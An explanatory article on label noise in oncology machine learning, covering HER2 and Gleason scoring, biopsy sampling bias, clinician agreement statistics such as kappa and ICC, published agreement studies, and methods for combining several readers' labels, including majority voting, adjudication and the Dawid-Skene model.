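# Label noise, clinician disagreement and tumour heterogeneity in oncology machine learning

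## How a cancer patient's data become a label, and where errors enter

Machine learning models in oncology learn from the records of past cancer patients to do part of a clinician's work on new ones, such as finding a tumour on a scan, grading it under the microscope, outlining it for radiotherapy or estimating whether it will return. Most of these models learn from answers supplied by people, called labels, such as a pathologist's grade, a radiation oncologist's outline or a relapse date typed into a record. Another expert might have answered differently, and the tumour may vary from one part to another. The labels therefore contain several kinds of error, which pass into the models and the studies used to evaluate them.

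The usual technique is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing an instance (such as a slide image) with a label (such as the pathologist's grade), and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then runs the model on unlabelled cases. Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the simplest approach assumes the examples are free of errors, but that real-world examples rarely are.

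A label is the diagnosis, grade, contour, outcome or other answer attached to a case, which a model learns from or is tested against. The reference standard is the procedure whose result testers treat as the right answer. In much of cancer pathology, that procedure is an expert looking at a slide, so the result is a trained opinion. Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the true state. The algorithm has no access to the true state, and a large neural network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless mole recorded as melanoma. The network can memorise that label from incidental lighting in the photograph without learning anything about melanoma.

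### The HER2 and Gleason scales

HER2 is a protein on the surface of breast cells. Some breast cancers carry extra copies of its gene and make far too much of the protein, and drugs that target HER2 work well against them. To find these cancers, a laboratory uses immunohistochemistry (IHC), which treats a thin slice of tumour with an antibody that sticks to HER2 and leaves a visible stain. A pathologist then scores the slice 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, based on how strongly and completely the stain outlines the cell membranes, and in what share of the invasive cancer cells. In its June 2025 reporting template, the College of American Pathologists also splits score 0 in two. *International Expert Consensus Recommendations for HER2 Reporting in Breast Cancer* (Rakha, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each result a clinical name.

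| Score | Membrane staining of invasive tumour cells | Clinical name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | HER2-null |
| 0+ | Faint and incomplete, in 10% of cells or fewer | HER2-ultralow |
| 1+ | Faint and incomplete, in more than 10% | HER2-low |
| 2+ | Weak to moderate and complete, in more than 10% | Equivocal: low or positive, depending on a gene test |
| 3+ | Intense and complete, in more than 10% | HER2-positive |

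After a 2+ the laboratory goes on to in situ hybridisation (ISH), which counts copies of the HER2 gene itself.

For years pathologists had no clinical reason to separate a HER2 score of 0 from 1+, as Rakha and colleagues recall, because patients with either score got no HER2 drug. That changed with trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy agent into cells with even a little HER2 on them. In August 2022 the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved it for patients who had already had chemotherapy and whose metastatic breast cancer scored 1+, or 2+ with a negative gene test. In January 2025 the FDA extended the approval to metastatic breast cancers that have hormone receptors and faint staining that still scores 0. None of the breast cancer uses in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) covers a tumour with no staining and a negative gene test. Some patients'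 eligibility for the drug therefore depends on faint staining around a few cells, and the scores in older databases come from pathologists who had little reason to look for it.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer on the Gleason scale, by the shape of its glands. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed, in pattern 4 they have fused or formed badly, and in pattern 5 there are hardly any. On a biopsy, the pathologist adds the number of the most extensive pattern to that of the highest other pattern. These two numbers determine the Gleason grade group: 1 for 3+3, 2 for 3+4, 3 for 4+3, 4 for a sum of 8, and 5 for a sum of 9 or 10. Groups 2 and 3 contain the same two patterns and differ only in which covers more of the cancer.

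### One biopsy, from needle to treatment

When a radiologist biopsies a breast lump with a hollow needle, the thin cores of tissue hold only a small part of the tumour. If HER2 varies across the tumour, the cores may miss the cells that would stain, and a score that is correct for the cores will then be wrong for the whole cancer. The College of American Pathologists lists this among the causes of false negatives and suggests considering a repeat test on a later specimen containing more tumour.

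Delays in handling the tissue can also cause labelling errors. Rakha and colleagues recommend placing it in formalin within an hour and keeping it there for 6 to 72 hours. A longer delay before fixation weakens the stain, so a HER2-ultralow tumour can be scored as HER2-null. Sections stained more than six weeks after they are cut may also lose reactivity.

Antibody that is too concentrated stains normal cells, and antibody that is too dilute leaves cancerous ones unstained. Antibody also seems to pool at the edges of a tissue core, making cells there look more positive than those in the middle. A technician may then scan the entire glass slide to make a digital copy, called a whole-slide image, from which a model will learn.

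Next, a pathologist scores the slide. The score must be based on all the invasive tumour cells and no others, according to *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* (2025). Cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts often stain strongly, and counting them by mistake raises the score. The pathologist must also judge by eye whether more than 10% of the cells stain, and whether the stain is faint, weak or moderate. As a rule of thumb, Rakha and colleagues suggest that staining visible through the ×10 objective typically counts as weak, while faint staining usually needs ×20.

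The pathologist then records the score on a form. The form in Allison and Krishnamurti's (2025) *Reporting Template for Reporting Results of Biomarker Testing of Specimens from Patients* lets the pathologist tick "cannot be determined", describe an unusual pattern in words, or record that separate patches of the tumour score differently. A research database with one column for HER2 has no place for these details, so whoever fills it in picks a number, and may mistype it. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists other sources of error in medical labels, including software that extracts labels from written reports and the removal of identifying details from records.

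The same HER2 score can also mean different things at different times. *HER2 Intratumoral Heterogeneity in Breast Cancer, an Evolving Concept* (2023) reports that the American guideline required staining in more than 30% of invasive cells for a positive result in 2007, but in more than 10% from 2013. A tumour with intense staining in 20% of its invasive cells would have changed category even though the slide was the same. The meaning of a 0 is now changing too. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports that pathologists who follow the current template record ultralow staining explicitly, where they might once have written a generic 0. Laboratories adopt the change on different dates. Alberta Health Services' *Updated reporting of HER2 breast biomarker assay immunohistochemistry* (2026) says Edmonton switched on 12 January 2026, after Calgary, so for a while Calgary's reports distinguished ultralow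 staining from other 0 results and Edmonton's did not.

A developer then pairs the recorded score with the slide image and trains a model on thousands of such pairs. A tumour can yield several blocks of tissue, and the laboratory may have tested only one, so a developer who attaches the patient's score to every slide may mislabel some of them.

Finally, the model scores another patient's slide as 0 or 1+, and an oncologist weighs that score when choosing her treatment. A false 0 can keep her from getting a drug that might have helped, while a false 1+ can expose her to one that carries an FDA boxed warning because it has caused fatal lung disease in some patients.

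### Four problems that look alike in a database

If the database has a 0 for the first woman's tumour and a later reading has a 1+, the pathologist may have decided on 1+ and a clerk typed 0 by mistake. Anyone who checks the entry against the report can then find the right score.

Labels can also differ because two competent people judged the same slide differently. Interobserver variability is variation between people assessing the same case, and intraobserver variability is variation between one person's assessments of it on separate occasions. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) attribute disagreement between experts to training, experience and diagnostic thresholds, and an expert's disagreement with herself often to fatigue or cognitive bias. Researchers can measure either kind, commonly with kappa, which corrects for the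 agreement expected by chance. Checking the records does not resolve these disagreements, because each entry accurately records the assessor's judgement.

Some tumours have no clearly correct HER2 label, because the true state is a quantity and the label is a category. The share of cells that stain and the strength of the stain are both continuous, but the scale divides them into steps. A tumour with faint staining in 9% of its cells scores 0+ and one with 11% scores 1+, though no biological change occurs at 10%. *Consensus Guidelines on Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2 (HER2)-Low Testing* (2024) names results near this mark as a source of variable scoring. The gene test has the same problem. For one group of borderline gene results, the College of American Pathologists warns that a repeat test on a sample close to the threshold will quite likely differ by chance alone, and recommends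 calling the sample negative without retesting it, unless the stain is 3+. That convention is sensible for treatment, but it does not reveal a true category, so "label noise" is an awkward term here. Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2018) argue in *A giant with feet of clay* that patients throughout medicine often fall between the textbook categories, and that better instruments will not conclusively solve this.

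The remaining possibility is that the label is correct for the sample, but the sample doesn't represent the tumour. The needle core is a 0, for example, while the rest of the tumour is a 1+. Sampling bias here means error that arises because a biopsy captures only part of a tumour that varies from place to place. Ten pathologists could agree about the core and still be wrong about the patient. A second opinion on the same slide can catch a slip or expose a difference of judgement, but it does little for a borderline case and nothing to correct sampling bias.

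### Three forms of tumour heterogeneity

Tumour heterogeneity, the biological variation that causes sampling bias, also exists between patients. Two women can both have HER2 3+ breast cancer but differ in hormone receptors, growth rate and response to treatment. Their shared label is correct but doesn't record these differences, so a model trained on one hospital's mix of patients may do badly on another's.

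Different parts of a single tumour can have different HER2 scores. If distinct clusters of 3+ cells make up more than 10% of the cancer, the College of American Pathologists tells pathologists to report the whole case as 3+, even when the rest of the tumour does not overexpress HER2. A tumour with 3+ clusters making up 15% of its cells and no staining elsewhere therefore enters the database as 3+. If a developer cuts its slide into small tiles and labels every tile 3+, most of the labels will be wrong.

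Tumours also change over time, as they spread and as treatment kills some cells and spares others. *Multiparametric MRI and artificial intelligence for non-invasive HER2 assessment in breast cancer* (2026) concludes that a biopsy from one site is prone to sampling error, and that pathology therefore has limits as a reference standard. Rakha and colleagues explain that, under current guidance, a single HER2-low sample at any point in the illness makes a patient eligible for consideration for trastuzumab deruxtecan. Patients who have more biopsies therefore have more chances to be labelled HER2-low.

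### Random and systematic errors

Errors can be random or systematic, and Cabitza and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a target. Random errors scatter the points widely, while systematic errors shift them to one side of the bullseye. They add that in medicine the bullseye can move, because a different gold standard may give a different correct answer.

Random errors are the easier ones to live with in training, and a little algebra shows why. Take a yes-or-no label that flips with the same probability η in every case, where η is below one half. Suppose a model is wrong about the truth in a share R of cases. It disagrees with the recorded label when the model is wrong and the label right, which happens in a share R(1 − η), or when the model is right and the label wrong, a share (1 − R)η. The two add up to

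η + (1 − 2η)R.

When the label noise rate η is 10%, a model with a true error of 5% appears to have an error of 14%, and one with a true error of 15% appears to have an error of 22%. Both look worse than they are, but the better model still has the lower apparent error. Diochnos shows that an algorithm can therefore still learn by picking the model that disagrees least with the labels, though it needs more examples as the noise grows.

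More data from the same source do not correct systematic errors. If one laboratory uses too dilute an antibody and scores 1+ tumours as 0, a model that reproduces this error will match the labels best, and training on more of that laboratory's cases will reinforce it.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses a scheme that classifies label noise by what the risk of error depends on. Noise is "completely at random" when every case has the same risk, "at random" when the risk depends only on the true class, and "not at random" when it also depends on the features of the case. Borra and colleagues give an example of class-dependent error, in which observers systematically confuse high-grade dysplasia, an advanced precancerous change, with invasive cancer. A noise transition matrix describes such errors by listing how often each true class receives each label.

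A single table of error rates for each class cannot describe errors that depend on the case. A 1+ tumour with 12% of its cells stained is far more likely to be mislabelled 0 than one with 80% stained, although both belong to the same class. *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating* (2024) makes this point about endoscopic images of polyps, where atypical examples are mislabelled more often. In symbols, P(recorded label | true label) becomes P(recorded label | true label, image). Much of the disagreement in pathology is probably of this kind, and it is harder to correct because the errors are concentrated in borderline cases, where good training examples matter most.

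### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, use "exact reproducibility" to mean getting identical numbers when the same analysis is rerun. This requires the same data, code and random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance steps in training. A study with wrong labels can still meet this standard, because a rerun with the same labels gives the same wrong result. Unrecorded changes to the label file can prevent exact reproduction, for instance when someone corrects slips, or rescores old 0s as 0+, between the first run and the second.

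Repeating the study on new patients is a harder test. Colliot and colleagues distinguish between using a fresh sample from the same population (statistical reproducibility) and using patients at other hospitals or with other characteristics (conceptual reproducibility). Random label errors make results less precise, so small studies disagree by chance. Systematic errors cause problems mostly at other hospitals, where a model that has learned one laboratory's labelling habit will fail if the local habit is different. If the second laboratory shares the habit, the model will pass and nobody will notice the error. Differences between patients' tumours can also make the repeat study fail, even when every label is right.

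The third sense is measurement reproducibility, meaning whether measuring the same patient twice gives the same answer. For HER2, the second measurement could be a new reading of the old slide, a new stain or a new core. Observer variability affects the new reading, faults in handling and staining affect the new stain, and variation within the tumour affects the new core. Any of these can change the result in a borderline case. If the new core is taken a year later, after treatment, a changed score may mean that the test was inconsistent or that the tumour changed, and an oncologist cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

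## Measuring how far clinicians agree

Before paying for thousands of labels, a developer can ask several clinicians to read the same small set of cases and count how often their answers differ. This agreement study shows how much the labels will depend on who assigns them, and in which categories, though it can't show who is right. The developer can then rewrite the instructions before collecting the full set of labels.

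### Setting up the study

Measured agreement depends largely on which cases are chosen, because nearly everyone agrees on the easy ones. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, began with 19,498 biopsies from registries in Vermont and New Hampshire. They grouped these by the original diagnosis, the woman's age and the density of her breasts, then drew cases at random within each combination. They rejected a case only for practical reasons, such as a damaged slide or too little tissue. Because atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) are uncommon, they included more than the natural share of each to have enough to measure. Atypia is an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. In DCIS, the cancer cells are still inside the milk ducts.

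Taking every eligible case in order of arrival shows how far clinicians agree in routine work more accurately than picking cases that have already caused disagreement. One comparison in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) used 548 prostate biopsy cores to which two pathologists had given different Gleason scores. Three pathologists' agreement on those cores ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 on the weighted kappa scale, which is explained below. These values are a poor guide to how far they would agree on ordinary cores.

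Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, used simulation to estimate how many readers and cases an agreement study needs. They assumed a three-category scale and an expected kappa of 0.75, and wanted a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.20. Five readers and 30 cases achieved that in 81% of simulated studies. Increasing the number of readers to eight raised the figure to about 90%, whereas keeping five readers and doubling the cases raised it to 99.7%. Adding cases therefore improved precision more than adding readers did. But five readers from one department reveal little about pathologists elsewhere, however many cases they read.

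The readers in an agreement study should resemble the people who will label the data. If specialists will set the reference standard and generalists will label the training data, the study needs both. Job titles are a weak guide to who is a specialist. *The PAR dataset* (2025), a collection of prostate biopsies from Iraq, notes that the distinction between a general pathologist and a uropathologist (a specialist in urinary and prostate disease) varies between countries and clinics.

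Each reader works alone, without seeing the original report or anyone else's answer. Oster and colleagues had new slides cut and stained for every case so that differences in staining would not be mistaken for differences of opinion. Their form also asked whether the case was borderline, how hard it was and whether the reader would want a second opinion. They acknowledge that readers who know they are being tested may still give the answer they think the examiner wants.

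Some readers should then see the same slides again, after enough time to forget them. For *Diagnostic reproducibility*, US pathologists read 60 breast slides twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia, according to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. For atypia, pathologists agreed with themselves about as often as with one another, so having one pathologist label every slide would not make those labels consistent.

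Agreement can also be checked during labelling. In *Variability Matters*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied 120 pathologists who were marking cells for a detection model, and added control images to their work without telling them. Mean kappa on the controls was 0.43. The team scored each pathologist by how closely their labels matched those of the colleague who had labelled the most controls, then trained models on different groups' labels. Labels from the closest quarter of pathologists gave a better model than labels from the furthest quarter (a detection score of 60.8 against 58.9 out of 100) for about the same labelling time. Dropping the furthest quarter gave 62.2, against 61.8 for the full set, and would have saved nearly 600 hours. The gains in score are small, and matching one colleague does not make a label correct, but the saving in experts' time is considerable.

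### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of cases that two readers put in the same category, divided by the number of cases. With more than two readers, researchers usually average it over all pairs. Its drawback is that two people who assigned categories at random would still match now and then. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

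κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. pₑ is the sum, over all categories, of the product of the two readers' rates of using each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also be negative, which may mean that one reader reversed the scale.

Suppose two pathologists read 100 biopsies for atypia and agree on 80. This could happen if each calls atypia in 20 biopsies, though not exactly the same 20, or if each calls it in 50.

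| | Each calls atypia in 20 | Each calls atypia in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both call atypia | 10 | 40 |
| Only the first does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 70 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

If two pathologists agree on 80 of 100 cases and each calls atypia in 20, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If each calls atypia in 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Two people who both say "no atypia" four times out of five will often agree by chance, so 80% agreement is less impressive in the first example. Chance alone would produce 32 disagreements in the first example and 50 in the second, compared with the 20 observed in each.

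The lower kappa reflects a real difference in the table, although statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa a paradox. When one pathologist calls atypia, the other concurs only half the time in the first version and four times out of five in the second. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend reporting this kind of agreement separately for each category. Their data came from two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53, for a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers artificially rebalanced the categories and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

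A kappa measured on a set rich in atypia therefore doesn't apply to a clinic where atypia is rare. Vanbelle and colleagues advise reporting the mix of cases and a simple measure such as percentage agreement alongside kappa. They also advise against using the popular tables that convert kappa into words such as "fair" or "substantial", because the cut-offs are subjective.

### Grades in order, and scores on a continuous scale

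Ordinary kappa counts a confusion of Gleason grade groups 1 and 2 as heavily as one of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ v_jk p_jk) / (Σ v_jk e_jk)

The sums run over every pair of grades j and k. Here p_jk is the share of cases in which the first reader gives j and the second gives k, e_jk is the share expected by chance, and v_jk is the penalty. The penalty is the number of steps between the grades, |j − k|, under linear weights and (j − k)² under quadratic weights. Mistaking group 1 for group 5 carries four times the penalty of mistaking it for group 2 under linear weights, and sixteen times the penalty under quadratic weights.

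The choice of weighting can change kappa substantially. Vanbelle and colleagues give the example of 33 fetal heart tracings that two experts sorted into three ordered categories. The experts agreed on 23 and were one category apart on the other ten. For these readings, ordinary kappa is 0.55, linear kappa is 0.66 and quadratic kappa is 0.77. Researchers who grade prostate cancer often report quadratic kappa, so their figures tend to look better than ordinary kappas from other fields.

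For measurements on a continuous scale, such as the percentage of cells that stain, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. (Outlines of tumours call for measures of overlap instead.) It is the share of all the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = V_patients / (V_patients + V_readers + V_error)

V_patients is the variance between patients, V_readers is the variance from readers who habitually score high or low, and V_error is the remaining variance. Quadratic kappa estimates nearly the same quantity as the intraclass correlation, and both depend on the sample. The same reading errors lower both coefficients more when all patients have between 5% and 15% staining than when they range from 0% to 100%.

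### Breast biopsies in eight US states

The B-Path study, led by Joann Elmore of the University of Washington, used the test sets that Oster and colleagues built. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that 115 practising pathologists each read 60 of the 240 cases, with one slide per case, giving 6,900 interpretations. Three internationally known breast pathologists set the reference standard by reading every case separately, then discussing those on which they differed until they reached a consensus. The participants matched that consensus in 75.3% of interpretations.

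| Panel's diagnosis | Participants gave the same | Gave a more severe one | Gave a less severe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Agreement with the panel rose only slightly with experience, from 72% among pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week to 80% among those who saw 20 or more. The panel members themselves agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases before their discussions, and for atypia their first opinions matched the eventual consensus 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the panel's categories predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' do. The 48% is therefore a rate of agreement with three respected colleagues, and some of the diagnoses in the remaining 52% may not be mistakes.

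The main objection to the headline figure is that hard cases were over-represented. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The effect is easy to see, because the overall figure is just the average of the four rates, weighted by the test's mix of cases:

0.30 × 87 + 0.30 × 48 + 0.30 × 84 + 0.10 × 96 = 75.3

The average agreement changes with the mix of diagnoses, even if no pathologist reads any slide differently. Elmore and colleagues later reweighted the results to match the mix among American women in their fifties, and estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of single-slide diagnoses.

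The objection is therefore right that 75.3% underestimates agreement in everyday practice, but agreement on atypia remains poor. In the reweighted analysis, the panel would downgrade 53.6% of the participants' atypia diagnoses and upgrade 8.6%, confirming fewer than four in ten. This share is lower than the 48% in the table because it measures how often a diagnosis of atypia is confirmed, which the 48% does not. Benign biopsies are so common in practice that even if only a small share are wrongly called atypia, they can outnumber the true cases. A developer who enriches a training set with atypia should also expect label quality closer to the 75% found in the test than to the 92% estimated for clinical practice.

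Another objection is that participants saw only one slide per case. In practice a pathologist can look at several slides, order special stains or ask a colleague, and The ASCO Post reports the researchers' view that real accuracy may be higher for those reasons. But the single slide may also have raised participants' accuracy, because the panel had picked the one that best represented its diagnosis, which nobody has done beforehand in a clinic. The objection is also much weaker when pathologists are labelling images for a model, since they often have only one slide then too.

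### Specialists and generalists grading prostate cancer

Ten urologic pathologists graded 46 prostate biopsies for *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001). Their weighted kappas for the Gleason score ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, and their unweighted kappas for four broad groups of scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The companion paper, *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma: General pathologists* (2001), gave 38 biopsies to 41 general pathologists in Georgia, whose overall kappa for the same groups was 0.435. The gap between specialists and generalists is probably wider than these kappas indicate, because the generalists graded an easier set, limited to biopsies on which at least seven of the ten specialists had agreed.

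More recent figures are similar. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* reports a usual range of agreement of 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists. The pathologists in that study reached 0.63.

Singhal, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, had two uropathologists and two general pathologists grade the same 425 biopsies. Quadratic kappa was 0.89 between the specialists and 0.69 between the generalists, but only 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist. The generalists agreed better with each other than with either specialist, which suggests that they share a habit of grading. If they were only less careful than the specialists, one would expect kappa for the mixed pairs to fall between 0.69 and 0.89. Two readers of each kind are too few to support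 that conclusion strongly, but other evidence also supports it.

The generalists in Georgia consistently graded lower than the specialists, including in 47% of readings of Gleason 7 tumours. The evidence review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a later study in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees graded lower than an expert consensus in 22.5% of readings and higher in 7.0%. This error is systematic, so if a dataset took its training labels from generalists and its test labels from specialists, a model would be marked wrong for accurately reproducing the generalists' low grades.

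### Early melanoma, and why the borders cause the trouble

Melanoma gives a check on whether the breast results came from an unusual mix of cases. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, collected 792 suspicious skin lesions consecutively at eight German university hospitals, with no extra helping of difficult ones. Eight expert pathologists each sorted all of them into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, ordinary mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. (Unanimity among eight is a much stiffer test than agreement between two, so the 53.5% isn't comparable with the breast study's 75.3%.)

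Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that handles more than two readers, was 0.70 for the whole panel. It was 0.73 for invasive melanoma and 0.74 for moles, but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, which has not yet grown below the skin's top layer. The raw counts also show low agreement on non-invasive melanomas, with the experts unanimous on only 10 of 73. Kappa alone would be weaker evidence, because a rare category can pull it down, as in the atypia example. No diagnosis won a majority for 33% of invasive melanomas up to 1 millimetre thick, compared with under 4% of thicker ones. The experts had no special stains, which may have made the early cases harder to diagnose than they are in a hospital.

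In both cancers the readers did well at the far end of the scale and badly in the middle. Part of the reason is simple geometry. Atypia has a neighbour on each side, benign change below and DCIS above, so a reader can miss it in either direction, while invasive cancer has nothing above it. The rest follows from cutting a continuum into steps. Suppose each reader, independently, has a probability p of placing a given case above some cut-off. The chance that two readers split over it is

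2p(1 − p).

If two readers each independently call a case positive with probability p, they disagree about 2% of the time when the case is far from the cut-off and p is 0.99, and half the time when it is at the cut-off and p is 0.5. Disagreement can differ this much even when the readers' eyesight and training are the same.

Prostate grading fits this account. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, most of the discrepancies fell between patterns 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. The eight biopsies on which the urologic pathologists in the 2001 study could not reach 70% agreement included tumours on the border between patterns. Readers also set the cut-offs differently. Looking at the same slides, one of the eight melanoma experts called 4.7% of all the lesions non-invasive melanoma and another called 18.6%.

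PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells that helps doctors choose patients for immunotherapy. In *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, six pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that carried it. On digital slides their intraclass correlation was 0.95, which is close to perfect. When the researchers sorted the same estimates into three categories (under 1%, 1% to 49%, and 50% or more), kappa was 0.66. The two measures are on different scales, so the size of the drop means little. However, agreement was stronger for the top category, where kappa was 0.87, than for the other two, where it was below 0.6. If one pathologist estimates 0.5% and another 2%, their estimates fall into different categories, and a developer who records only the category loses the evidence that they nearly agreed.

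Readers often know when a case is close to a diagnostic boundary. In the B-Path study, they agreed with the panel in 82% of interpretations when they did not want a second opinion and in 63% when they did. Adding a "borderline" box to the labelling form takes almost no effort, and it lets readers flag many of the labels most likely to change with the next reader.

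## Combining several opinions into one reference label

When clinicians disagree about a case, a developer who wants one label can trust one expert, take a vote, ask the clinicians to discuss the case, or use a statistical model that gives better clinicians more weight. She can also keep the spread of opinion as a soft label, such as 67% cancer and 33% benign. Her choice affects what the model learns and, if she merges the test labels the same way, how well it appears to perform.

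### One expert or a majority vote

Using one expert is cheapest, but the labels carry that person's habits, which nobody can detect from the labels alone. A majority vote takes the answer that most readers gave. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes readers are equally reliable and independent. When their accuracy differs a lot, the vote can be less accurate than the best reader. For example, if three independent readers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first reader's labels alone.

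Majority votes are also unstable near a diagnostic boundary. Suppose two thirds of all pathologists would call a certain lesion cancer. A panel of three drawn at random will vote benign 26% of the time, and two panels will disagree 38% of the time. A team that repeats a study with a new panel should therefore expect some borderline labels to change, even if every reader works carefully.

### Discussion and adjudication

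Readers who discuss a case can catch things that a vote can't, such as a small patch of cancer that only one of them noticed. Discussion takes a lot of expert time, so researchers tend to save it for test sets and the cases that need it. Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, used three rounds to label 550 test biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

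Three uropathologists first graded every biopsy alone. They agreed completely on 333. On another 139 they differed only slightly, for instance when one reader was a single grade group away from the other two, and the team used the majority grade. A disagreement over whether a biopsy was benign or cancerous never counted as slight. Fifteen biopsies were impossible to grade reliably. The remaining 63 went back to whichever pathologist had differed from the majority, who saw the colleagues' scores but not their names. This settled 36, and the three experts met to discuss the last 27.

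Only 5% of the biopsies needed a meeting, so the method is practical for a few hundred cases. Its weakness is that the final label doesn't show whether a pathologist who changed her grade in the second round, after seeing two colleagues' scores, had spotted a mistake or simply deferred to them. Keeping the first-round grades at least lets other researchers see how much the pathologists agreed before they saw each other's scores.

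### Weighting the readers: the Dawid-Skene model

A developer who knew how often each reader was wrong could give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate those error rates from patient records without knowing the true answers. Their model gives each reader a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. Its entry θₘ(j | k) is the probability that reader m answers j when the truth is k. The model also has a rate πₖ for each category, the share of cases that truly belong to it. If zᵢₘ is reader m's answer on case i, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the truth is k:

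qᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k) / Σₗ πₗ ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | l)

The numerator multiplies the share of cases in category k by the probability of each reader's answer if k is true. The denominator adds the same product over all categories, so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose three readers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge a case that is equally likely beforehand to be cancer or benign. The most accurate reader says cancer and the other two say benign. If the case is cancer, the probability of those three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is benign, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, but a majority vote would label the case benign.

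The label depends on the even starting odds. If only one in ten such cases were cancer, the same three answers would give a 0.31 probability of cancer, and benign would be the better label.

In practice nobody knows the error rates at the start. The method, called expectation-maximisation (EM), estimates the labels and the error rates in turn:

1. Give each case a provisional probability for each category, usually its share of the votes.
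2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct, and estimate the rates from them: πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(k), where N is the number of cases, and θₘ(j | k) = Σᵢ:zᵢₘ₌ⱼ qᵢ(k) / Σᵢ qᵢ(k). The top sum covers only the cases that reader m called j.
3. Put the new rates into Bayes' rule to get new probabilities for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the probabilities for Gleason grade group 2 add up to 40 across all cases, and 10 of that 40 comes from cases that one reader called group 1. Her estimated rate of grading group 2 tumours as group 1 is then 25%.

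Dawid and Skene describe EM as slow but sure, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that it is hard to know in general how good the solution is. In one favourable test, *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version of the method to the votes of an AI model that had to name the organ on a slide. Without being given the right answers, the method recovered the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. But each slide had a definite right answer, which a borderline tumour grade may not have.

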